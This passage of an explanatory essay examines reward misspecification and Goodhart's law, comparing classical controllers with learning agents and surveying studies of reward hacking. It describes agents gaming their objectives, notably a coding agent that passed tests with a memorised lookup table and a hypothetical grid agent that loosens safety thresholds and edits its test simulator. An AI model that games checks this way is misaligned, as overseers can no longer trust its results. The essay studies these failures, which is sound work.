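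Human supervision has the best evidence from real operation, which comes from the two Lion Air flights. They aren't a perfect comparison, because they differed in more than the crews' actions. French investigators also estimated that nearly all flights with an unnoticed mode error like Air Inter's landed safely.

Wiener said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car controlled by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He had already argued in 1960 that being able to intervene is not enough. He compared an operator without timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he doesn't know where his limbs are. The Air Inter pilots could have stopped the descent at any moment, but they didn't know they had a reason to.

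A simple structure may help here indirectly, because operators can learn a fixed rule and predict what it will do, though mode confusion shows that they often fail to. Wiener worried that when machines improve their own programs, designers and operators no longer understand how the machines reach their conclusions, and so cannot foresee the consequences in time to prevent them.

Simple controllers may also have stayed safe for several other reasons, which are hard to separate from one another. Engineers usually know the plant, bring a controller into service gradually, and then run it close to conditions they have tested. Wiener wrote that people normally look ahead tentatively, only to a certain point, and look further as new difficulties arise. He thought the designers of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step. The reactor in the table runs away once it leaves the tested range.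 Texas City failed during a start-up and Three Mile Island after a valve had stuck, which fits the view that staying near ordinary conditions had kept both plants safe.

Knowing the plant matters especially for a controller that plans with a model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of reward hacking to planning with a wrong model. It finds the same kind of impossibility for large policy sets, but no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets. A designer therefore cannot count on making an imperfect model safe by permitting only a short list of policies.

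Isolating the effect of structure would require comparing different controllers on plants with the same control authority, interlocks, staff and operating range. Neither Wiener nor Russell makes this comparison. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) comes closer with a traffic simulation in which a small neural network let a car merge onto a highway, while a larger one stopped the car to raise the average speed. However, neither network was a classical controller. For now, the historical claim is supported mainly by argument. The accidents refute it as a general claim about harm, but structure may still have kept controllers from exploiting their objectives.

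### What a restriction costs

The 2e bound compares the chosen policy with the best one in its class, which may be poor. Measured against the best policy of any kind, the loss has two parts:

total loss ≤ (best true score overall − best true score in the class) + 2e

Suppose a small class has a best true score of 7 and an e of 0.5, while a large class has a best true score of 10 and an e of 3. Choosing by the proxy guarantees a true score of at least 6 in the small class but only 4 in the large one, so a cautious designer would take the small class. If better measurement cuts e in the large class to 1, its guarantee rises to 8, while the small class cannot exceed 7 even with a perfect proxy. A restriction is therefore most useful while the objective is poor, and can limit the true score once the objective improves.

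Wahi's restricted method has this drawback too. A system that always produced the third output would have a true score of 0.90, but no permitted setting of the method's one number scores above about 0.61, even when the designer tunes it to the true values. Wiener's checkers program played the endgame clumsily because it used the same weights throughout, although priorities should change when the board is nearly empty. The PID controller reads only the temperature, so it cannot warm a house before its occupants wake.

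In the room with the lamp, the restriction did no harm, because the engineer knew that the heater was the right device and the restricted class still contained a good policy. Designers who use reinforcement learning often lack that knowledge. They let an agent search a large class of behaviours largely because they can't say in advance which ones are good, so it is also hard for them to know which ones they can safely remove.

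## What happens when a classical controller and a learning agent get the same objective?

One way to isolate the effect of structure is to run a classical controller and a learning agent on the same plant and judge both by the same score. Researchers often train the agent on that score for millions of steps but tune the classical controller by hand until its response looks acceptable. If the agent then scores better, the reason may only be that nobody tuned the classical controller for that score. Fairer comparisons use a search program to choose the classical controller's gains by the same score, or use a classical method that minimises the score directly.

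### Insulin for simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic illness, while too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a controller, most often a PID controller.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared PID control with learned neural-network policies on 30 virtual patients, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Neither controller had data on when a patient ate. The objective for both was to lower a risk score that treats glucose levels of 70 and 280 mg/dL as equally bad and rises steeply below 70. The researchers used a grid search to look for the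 PID gains with the lowest risk for each patient, and trained the learning agent on 16.5 years of simulated data per patient. The agent's inputs were the last four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses, whereas the PID controller used only the current error, the sum of errors over time and the latest change in error.

The agent's reward was the negative of the risk. Vernade and colleagues note that control engineers usually assume positive costs, because the aim is to reach a state where the cost is zero. The negative of such a cost is a reward that is never above zero. This makes no difference if all episodes are the same length. But in the insulin simulator, an episode ended as soon as glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, so an agent could stop losing reward by pushing glucose past either limit.

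Some invented figures show how large the incentive can be. Fox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for each five-minute step. An agent that holds the risk at 10 forever collects

−10 / (1 − 0.99) = −1,000

An agent that drives the patient to one of the limits in 20 steps, at a risk of 40 per step, collects

−40 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ −728

The second agent scores higher, although a real patient would probably be dead. Fox and colleagues foresaw this and added a penalty of 100,000 for crossing either limit, which would lower the second agent's total to about −82,500. On six patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures (ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%.

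The 4.2% failure rate looks like exploitation of the reward, but Fox and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of unstable training. An agent that had fully learned to end its episodes would fail in nearly every run, not in one of 24. But their normal procedure discarded any version of an agent that let glucose fall very low in trial runs, so it may have removed the worst exploiters before anyone counted them. Training problems alone could cause a failure rate this high. On seven patients, varying the meals and the sensor noise between training episodes cut the failure rate from 2.05% to 0.15% with no change to the reward.

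Training was so unstable that the results depended heavily on which version of the agent the researchers kept. Almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure when they kept the last version, and nearly a fifth did when they kept the one with the lowest risk in trial runs. They got the rate down to 0.07% by discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL and then choosing the one with the lowest risk from the rest.

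| | PID controller | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk | 8.86 | 6.50 |
| Median time with glucose too low | 1.98% | 0.73% |
| Median time with glucose too high | 24.71% | 26.17% |
| Catastrophic failures | 0.12% | 0.07% |

With the penalty and this selection in place, the agent did better than the PID controller on the shared score. It allowed slightly more high glucose in exchange for less low glucose, which the score penalises more heavily. The difference in catastrophic failures was small, with about 6 in 9,000 runs for the agent and 11 for the PID controller. Agents that started from another patient's network and trained further on their own patient failed in 0.22% of runs, more often than the PID controller. Such rare failures were also easy to miss, and Fox and colleagues saw none in a smaller test that covered more than 12 years of simulated time.

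The agent's advantage seems to come largely from its inputs and memory. It gave most of the insulin for a meal within an hour, which suggests that it inferred the meal from the glucose history. The PID controller took more than 90 minutes. When one patient's meal times became regular, the patient's risk fell by 24% with the agent and 12% with the PID controller.

The penalty also caused a failure. One virtual adolescent's glucose could stay below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. The agent for this patient quickly learned never to give insulin, since that avoided the huge penalty, and then stopped exploring. The patient's glucose was too high 97% of the time. The agent was probably failing to find a better policy rather than exploiting the reward, because less risky behaviour was available. When an agent started from another patient's network, the same adolescent's glucose was too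 high only 39% of the time.

For those transferred agents, Fox and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constant 100 added to every reward. If the risk is around 10, the agent receives about 90 per step and loses future rewards if it ends the episode. The constant does not change how policies rank when all episodes are equally long, but it can when an agent can influence their length. A control engineer who minimises a cost over a fixed period does not face this problem.

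### A plant where doing nothing scores well

The Industrial Benchmark simulates a generic plant and is meant to reproduce the delays, hidden states and conflicting goals of real plants. The controller has to raise an output from 50 to 70 and hold it there. It can adjust a main input called velocity and two others, gain and shift, which affect energy use and wear. The standard reward is minus the sum of energy use and wear, with no term for reaching the target.

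Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that this reward simply encourages inaction. They cite earlier work for the claim and did not test it. All of them work at Liveline Technologies, a company that applies AI to manufacturing. Their replacement reward for each step was

−[((70 − output) / 10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × wear]

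Leaving the output at 50 now incurs a penalty of 4 per step. A consumption of 400, a typical raw value, incurs a penalty of 2. Without the small weights, consumption would have far outweighed the scaled error.

Gu and colleagues then tuned a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) by trying 100 pairs of gains and keeping the pair with the highest total reward. The PI controller controlled only the velocity, with the other two inputs left at zero, and scored −291.56 over 200 steps. The best learning agent controlled all three inputs and scored −204.92. It had set one of the extra inputs to its minimum and the other to its maximum. When the researchers fixed those two inputs at the same values and tuned the PI controller again, it scored −203.46.

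Almost all of the best agent's advantage therefore came from two constants, the settings of the two extra inputs. With those set correctly, the PI formula could control the output as well as the neural network. Learning was useful for finding the settings, though a simpler search might have found them too. Trying the minimum, zero and maximum of each extra input with all 100 pairs of gains would take 900 runs of 200 steps, or 180,000 steps in total. Gu and colleagues trained this type of agent 50 times for 35,000 steps each, or 1.75 million steps in total.

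They needed many attempts because the results varied widely. For two of the three learning algorithms, the 50 results formed two clusters, one of agents that solved the task and one of agents that got stuck on poor behaviour. One failed agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70, where the error alone lowers the reward by 9 per step, so the agent scored very badly on its own reward. As with the adolescent who got no insulin, the agent failed because the search stopped at a bad policy, and a stronger optimiser might have avoided the failure.

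### Racing a drone

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order in the shortest time. Engineers usually split this task between a planner, which computes a trajectory specifying where the drone should be at each moment, and a controller, which follows it. The controller's cost function penalizes only distance from the trajectory and control effort, not finishing time or missed gates.

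Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two classical methods. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and follows it with model predictive control. Contouring control treats the plan as a path with no timetable, and trades progress along it against distance from it. The learned policy had no plan. At each step, its reward was

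(previous distance to the next gate) − (present distance) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. Apart from discounting, this works like the bonus for moving to a more promising state, so going back and forth earns nothing.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The table gives the share of flights that succeeded and the average lap times.

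| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The zeros make classical control look worse than it is. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections, and the real drone crashed immediately after launch. In earlier work with this method, researchers limited the planned thrust, and the drone completed every flight with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy had also been trained with random variations in thrust and drag, which partly prepared it for a drone that did not match the model.

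To find the cause of the difference, Song and colleagues trained a policy to follow the fastest trajectory, using the same quadratic cost as model predictive control. The policy followed the trajectory less closely than model predictive control did in both simulations, and both controllers performed badly in the realistic one. They also trained the same learning algorithm on two objectives, both times without random variations. In the realistic simulation, the policy trained to follow the trajectory failed, while the one trained to make progress through the gates passed them all. Song and colleagues concluded that learning won because "it optimizes a better objective", not because it optimised its objective better.

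They could not run model predictive control on the gate reward, because classical methods cannot optimise a function of that form. Contouring control comes closest to that objective, since it follows no timetable, and its results fall between those of the other two methods in the realistic simulation and on the real drone. This fits their explanation that a drone behind its timetable has to catch up, and may cut a corner or hit a gate, whereas the gate reward does not depend on where the drone should be at a given time.

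### Three meanings of "more aggressive"

People who say that learning agents optimise more aggressively may mean that an agent scores better on the objective with the same range of behaviours, that it can choose from a wider range, or that it works on the task directly instead of on an intermediate target. These differences matter when the objective is faulty. An agent that optimises better within the same range exploits the errors available there more fully. A wider range can make new errors exploitable. Working on the task directly avoids mistakes in the intermediate target, but also removes the protection that target gave against mistakes in the task reward.

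Recent comparisons give little support to the idea that learning is the better minimiser. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump. They gave model predictive control and two learning algorithms the same objective:

48 × energy + w × discomfort

Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours per square metre over two weeks, and discomfort in degree-hours outside the comfort limits. At w = 2, the largest weight used for all three controllers, the two learning agents used 1 to 2% less energy than model predictive control but caused twice as much discomfort. Calculated from the average results, the objective (lower is better) is about 117 for model predictive control and about 127 and 131 for the agents. The comparison slightly favours model predictive control because it had a model of the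 building and exact forecasts, including the heat given off by people and appliances.

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Leveling the Playing Field* for drones that follow a moving target. They found that earlier studies had favoured learning by comparing trained policies with classical controllers that nobody had tuned for the task. Their own classical controller had two nested loops, one for position and one for orientation, and a search program chose its eight gains using the same reward that trained the neural network. On an ordinary drone, the network averaged 14.2 out of a maximum of 15, and the classical controller averaged 13.4. On a drone with a fixed arm, the network averaged 13.6 and the classical controller 13.8. The network corrected large errors faster but left a small error at the end, while the classical controller's error went to zero.

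A wider policy class can make a larger difference. Kunapuli and colleagues also tested the drone with an arm on catching thrown balls. When it had 1.09 seconds to reach the ball, the best learned policy caught every ball and the classical controller caught 37%. With almost two seconds, both caught nearly all of them. A network that received the same position data as the classical controller also caught far more of the fast balls than the controller did, so position information did not explain the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suggested that the classical controller's nested loops limited how quickly the drone could move.

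The same experiments show a risk of the wider class. The researchers trained or tuned both controllers in a simple simulation without motor delays and limits, then tested them in a realistic one that included them. They then repeated the test with controllers prepared in the realistic simulation.

| Simulation used for training or tuning | Learned policy in the realistic test | Classical controller in the realistic test |
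|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Realistic | 13.1 | 12.6 |

The search could adjust only eight gains, so it had little room to fit behaviour to the peculiarities of the wrong simulation, while the network had enough freedom to depend on them. These scores support the claim that a restricted structure protects against errors, although the error here was in the model of the drone, not the reward. The protection doesn't extend to every kind of error. When the researchers varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20%, the classical controller fell to 12.0, while a network trained without such variation still averaged 13.3.

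The network from the simple simulation and a policy from Song and colleagues' study both learned to follow a given trajectory in a simplified simulation, and both did badly in a realistic one. Song and colleagues' policy for the gate reward did not do badly there, even when it had trained without random variations. The trajectory, as an intermediate target, is therefore likely part of the problem.

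Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, report a larger advantage for learning when a car has to recover after losing control. From 294 starting states, a simple steering controller recovered in 38, model predictive control in 43 and a learned policy in 109. This is weaker evidence about optimisation, because the methods differed in their objectives and capabilities. The steering controller could not brake or accelerate. Model predictive control used a simpler tyre model, since the full one takes too long to compute while driving. Its cost function also penalised sideways motion, whereas the learned policy had first practised racing by drifting. Ilie and colleagues say they do not claim to beat the best classical controllers for drifting.

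Of the three meanings, the removal of an intermediate target has the most direct evidence, but the result depends on the task reward being sound. The gate reward was a proxy for lap time, and in the simple simulation the policy trained on it was slower than trajectory tracking. Its advantage was that it still led to good flying when the model was wrong. If the reward had left out collisions, the lack of a plan could have been a disadvantage, because an engineer can check before the flight whether a planned trajectory passes through a wall.

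### When the shared objective is wrong

Liebeskind and colleagues' house is an unplanned test of a bad objective. When the weight on discomfort, w, is low enough, never heating the house minimizes the objective. This policy causes 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort, so at w = 0.02 the objective is about 48, all from discomfort. Heating the house as the controllers did at w = 2 would bring the objective above 100 from energy alone.

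Model predictive control and both learning agents left the heating off at the lowest weights. The learning agents started to heat at somewhat lower weights than model predictive control, which planned only 24 hours ahead. Across the range, changing the weight affected energy and comfort far more than changing the algorithm did. A classical method that optimises a bad cost function can therefore go wrong in much the same way as a learning agent.

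The simulated house also came with an ordinary PI controller. It held the room just above the lower comfort limit and caused only 59 degree-hours of discomfort. Its cost at w = 0.02 is about 121, far worse than with no heating at all. The same controller with both gains set to zero would have done nothing and left the house cold. It kept the house warm because it had a sensible setpoint and nobody had searched for gains that lowered the faulty cost.

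A search over PID gains could also go wrong in the other two simulated plants. If the Industrial Benchmark's standard reward does favour inaction, a grid search on that reward would choose gains close to zero. In the insulin simulator, a search that minimised the total risk in each run might select gains high enough to cause an early overdose, because the run would end before much risk had added up. Such a search would exploit the score by adjusting only two or three numbers. An engineer tuning by hand would reject the same gains after watching one run.

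These faults are easy to exploit because an agent only has to do nothing or give far too much insulin to score well. The policy classes should matter more when exploiting a fault takes several coordinated steps, or an actuator that the classical controller cannot reach, such as the lamp beside the temperature sensor. None of these experiments included such a fault, so they cannot show how much a fixed structure would have helped against one.

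## Does stronger optimisation make a wrong objective worse?

Even a weak search can find faults like doing nothing or giving far too much insulin. In the simplest model of a search, more search on the same faulty proxy doesn't give designers less of what they want, although it should if learning systems are more dangerous because they search harder.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a designer scores candidate policies with

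proxy = true value + error

and keeps the one with the highest score. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the average results.

| Number of candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

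The winner's score is half true value and half error, because both vary equally. Searching a million candidates instead of a hundred nearly doubles the overestimate. It also widens the gap in true value between the winner and the best candidate from 0.73 to 1.42, but the winner's true value nearly doubles too. The larger search does harm only if someone relies on the score, for example by giving up a sure option worth 4 for a winner that scores 6.88 but is worth 3.44.

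The saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call the bell-curve case "benign". Among candidates with very high scores, the proxy hardly predicts which is better, but their average true value keeps rising as the scores rise. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value is

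(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × proxy score

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a higher score means a lower true value. A designer would probably notice this early, because the proxy misleads at every score. In this model more selection either always helps or always hurts, since the multiplier is constant. The true value can rise and then fall only if something else happens. One possibility is that very large errors are much more common than a bell curve implies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that further selection can then become useless or harmful. Another possibility is that the agent raises its score by sacrificing something the designer values.

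### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that can improve several things people care about, but only within a shared limit. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the quantities' squares at 100. The proxy includes only the first two quantities because they are easier to measure.

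Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement, and 7 each for diversity and well-being. These values are invented, but the rest follows from the limit.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early gains are real, because the system had given too little weight to revenue and engagement. The last gain is the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 1% while wiping out what remains of diversity and well-being. Stopping at a proxy score of 10 would give the best possible result, but a designer couldn't identify that point from the proxy alone.

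Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every good that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This need not lower the true value overall. If the system above had started with 1, 1, 2 and 2, complete optimisation would have raised the true value from 6 to 14.14.

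Their main theorem adds two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect the first condition with diminishing returns, where each further unit of a good is worth less or requires giving up more of the others. They also show two remedies. If the agent can hold the omitted goods constant, a gain on a suitable proxy is also a true gain, and if people can replace the proxy regularly as conditions change, they can keep benefiting. The first remedy is hard to apply because the designer may not know what the proxy omits.

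### Why the two scores part company

A proxy reward can include everything we value and still lead to bad results if it weights those things wrongly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically by representing each policy by its visit counts, the tally of its actions in each state. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and a reward function is a direction in that space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along the face towards a higher proxy score. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch raises both, but the slide may raise only the proxy.

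For example, a household robot divides three hours a day between idling, tidying and washing. Its owner values an hour of tidying at 2 and an hour of washing at 1, but the proxy swaps these values. The robot starts by spending one hour on each of the three activities.

| Stage | Idling | Tidying | Washing | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
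| End | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The robot raises the proxy fastest by replacing idling with washing, which also benefits the owner. Once the idle time is gone, it can raise the proxy only by washing instead of tidying, which leaves the owner worse off. The best day for the owner is three hours of tidying, worth 6. The loss of 3 is within the bound of 2e = 6 from the discussion of restricted controllers, but that bound does not show when the decline begins.

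Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. The designer estimates the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the visit counts falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. For the robot, the second stretch is half as steep as the first, so the rule stops training at the right moment for any θ above 30 degrees. The real angle is 60 degrees, but if the designer set θ to 20 degrees, training would continue past that moment.

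To see how often a decline occurs, they generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Their stopping rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% doesn't predict how often the true reward will decline in real projects, because designers do not choose rewards at random. It does show that the decline is not inevitable, and that it is not rare even in environments that weren't designed to cause it.

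### Safe under any search

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A designer might prefer such a proxy because searching harder for policies that score well on it cannot lower the true reward. The washing robot's proxy is hackable because the robot's last step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Small inaccuracies can be harmless. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the cleaning robot's owner, but the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot cleans only whole rooms, this pair of rewards is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the owner values the kitchen more (3 against 2.5).

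Almost no proxy stays unhackable once the agent may act at random. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can choose its policy by lottery at the start. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy scores the same on the proxy as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best policy and a 30% chance of the worst, but the same on the true reward as a lottery with only a 30% chance of the best. A lottery with equal chances of the two then scores below the third policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The contradiction disappears only if the two percentages agree for every policy, and then both rewards rank all policies the same way.

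Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only misranked policy has a low proxy score and a high true reward. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it does little harm if its reward ranks that solution poorly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, which defines reward hacking as the optimised policy having a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The washing robot passes this test if its first-day behaviour is the base policy, because its true reward is still 3 at the end. The looser test suits decisions about whether to deploy a system. The stricter one gives a warning before training starts, but almost every proxy fails it.

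### Nine wrong rewards

These results show when a decline is possible. In 2022, Pan and colleagues published the first systematic experiments on whether it happens as agents become more capable. They used four environments: simulations of traffic and of a government's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and the insulin simulator described earlier. They wrote nine faulty proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

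| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with larger networks? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
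| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

A wrong weight caused harm in one case out of four, while replacing or omitting a quantity caused harm in three out of four. This is consistent with the model of omitted goods, but nine proxies are too few to be conclusive.

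In the highway merge mentioned earlier, the objective uses average speed in place of commuting time. Stopping the merging car on its ramp can raise that average, as an example with invented numbers shows. If twenty cars and the merging car all travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the merging car stays stopped and the other twenty travel at 22, the average over all twenty-one is 20.95, even though the merging driver never completes the commute. Stopping the car is the better solution to the problem as the designers wrote it, and the small networks had failed to find it.

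Network size is an imperfect measure of how hard an agent optimises, so Pan and colleagues also varied other things. When they rounded the car's acceleration to finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had caused no drop with the same proxy, so a designer who varied only network size would have missed the decline.

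Some faulty proxies worked well. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, a few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

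The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of true objective. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the cost to a patient with little money. At their prices, one emergency visit cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who cared mainly about health would say the larger networks did better.

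In most of the simulations, except the highway case with average speed, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across test runs, even after training had pushed the true reward down. A designer therefore cannot show that a proxy is safe by checking that it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller network. Each of their detectors did little better than guessing on at least one of the five tasks.

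### Newer results that point both ways

More recent experiments use language models, which are far larger than Pan and colleagues' networks, and some find a similar threshold. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit its evaluator in only 8% of cases, compared with 45% to 50% for three models with 7 to 8 billion. The small model had also barely learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, which may be why it rarely exploited it.

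Other studies found less reward hacking in stronger or larger models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They showed the agents tests of individual features and kept back a second set that combined the same features. They measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time with an improved reward and clean data.

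SpecBench's measure includes more than gaming. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. But a weak model may also write features that work separately and fail together because it can't design a large program. Some of the advantage of stronger models may therefore be ordinary competence. Letting the same agent search for longer did not reliably help. The gap persisted, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

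The results may differ because the intended behaviour scores better on some proxies than on others. In the highway task, parking the car scores higher than merging, so a better optimiser parks it. In SpecBench, a working program passes every visible test, so no exploit can score higher. A stronger model can then reach the top score by writing a working program, while a weaker one may be able to raise its score only with an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation with a test of five models, most of which cheated more often as the tasks became harder. None of these experiments varied the score of the intended behaviour while holding the model and the task fixed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

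Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but safe, but a supremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to achieve that goal. They prove that, under their conditions, a safe proxy would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Each safe outcome takes many bits to specify, and the proxy must cover a great many of them because any particular one may be unattainable.

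The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting similar outcomes share a value, but people's preferences are far more structured than that. They also prove that limited optimisation can help. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a better result than the starting point, provided that the policies that look equally good at the start are not in fact equally good. The proof doesn't specify which proxy to use or how much pressure to apply.

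### Random faults and errors that a search selects

One of their hypothetical examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve its score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

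The altimeter on the Turkish Airlines flight, by contrast, would have failed whatever speed the pilots had selected. Engineering sensors usually fail like this, from wear, bad calibration or interference. But an optimiser selects for errors that make the reading too favourable. Even in the bell-curve example, where the errors averaged zero over all candidates, the winner out of a hundred had an average error of 1.77.

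An engineer can't assume that a rare sensor error will rarely affect a strong optimiser. Suppose one behaviour in a thousand makes a sensor read far too high. A controller that picks a behaviour without regard to the reading has a 0.1% chance of picking that one. An agent that tries all thousand and keeps the one with the highest reading will pick it every time.

Adding a second sensor greatly helps the controller. If each sensor is fooled by one behaviour in a thousand, independently of the other, and the system uses the lower reading, only one behaviour in a million fools it. But an agent that samples a million behaviours at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fools both sensors. Learning algorithms rarely sample at random. They move towards whatever has just raised the score, so they can need far fewer attempts if the reading rises gradually as the behaviour gets closer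 to one that fools the system.

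## What changes when the objective is learned from human preferences?

When a reward model learned from people's choices supplies the objective, it takes the place of a sensor. It turns behaviour into a number, and the agent searches for behaviour that makes the number high. Engineers have long managed imperfect instruments by establishing the range in which an instrument is accurate, watching for drift, installing a second instrument as a check and recalibrating while the instrument is in use. All of these practices have counterparts for reward models.

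### From choices to a score

The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that every answer has a score r and that people choose between two answers with the probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 88 of 100. The formula gives 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2, so scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C fit these choices. These scores also predict that people would choose A over C about 95% of the time, although nobody compared those two. If most people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores would fit.

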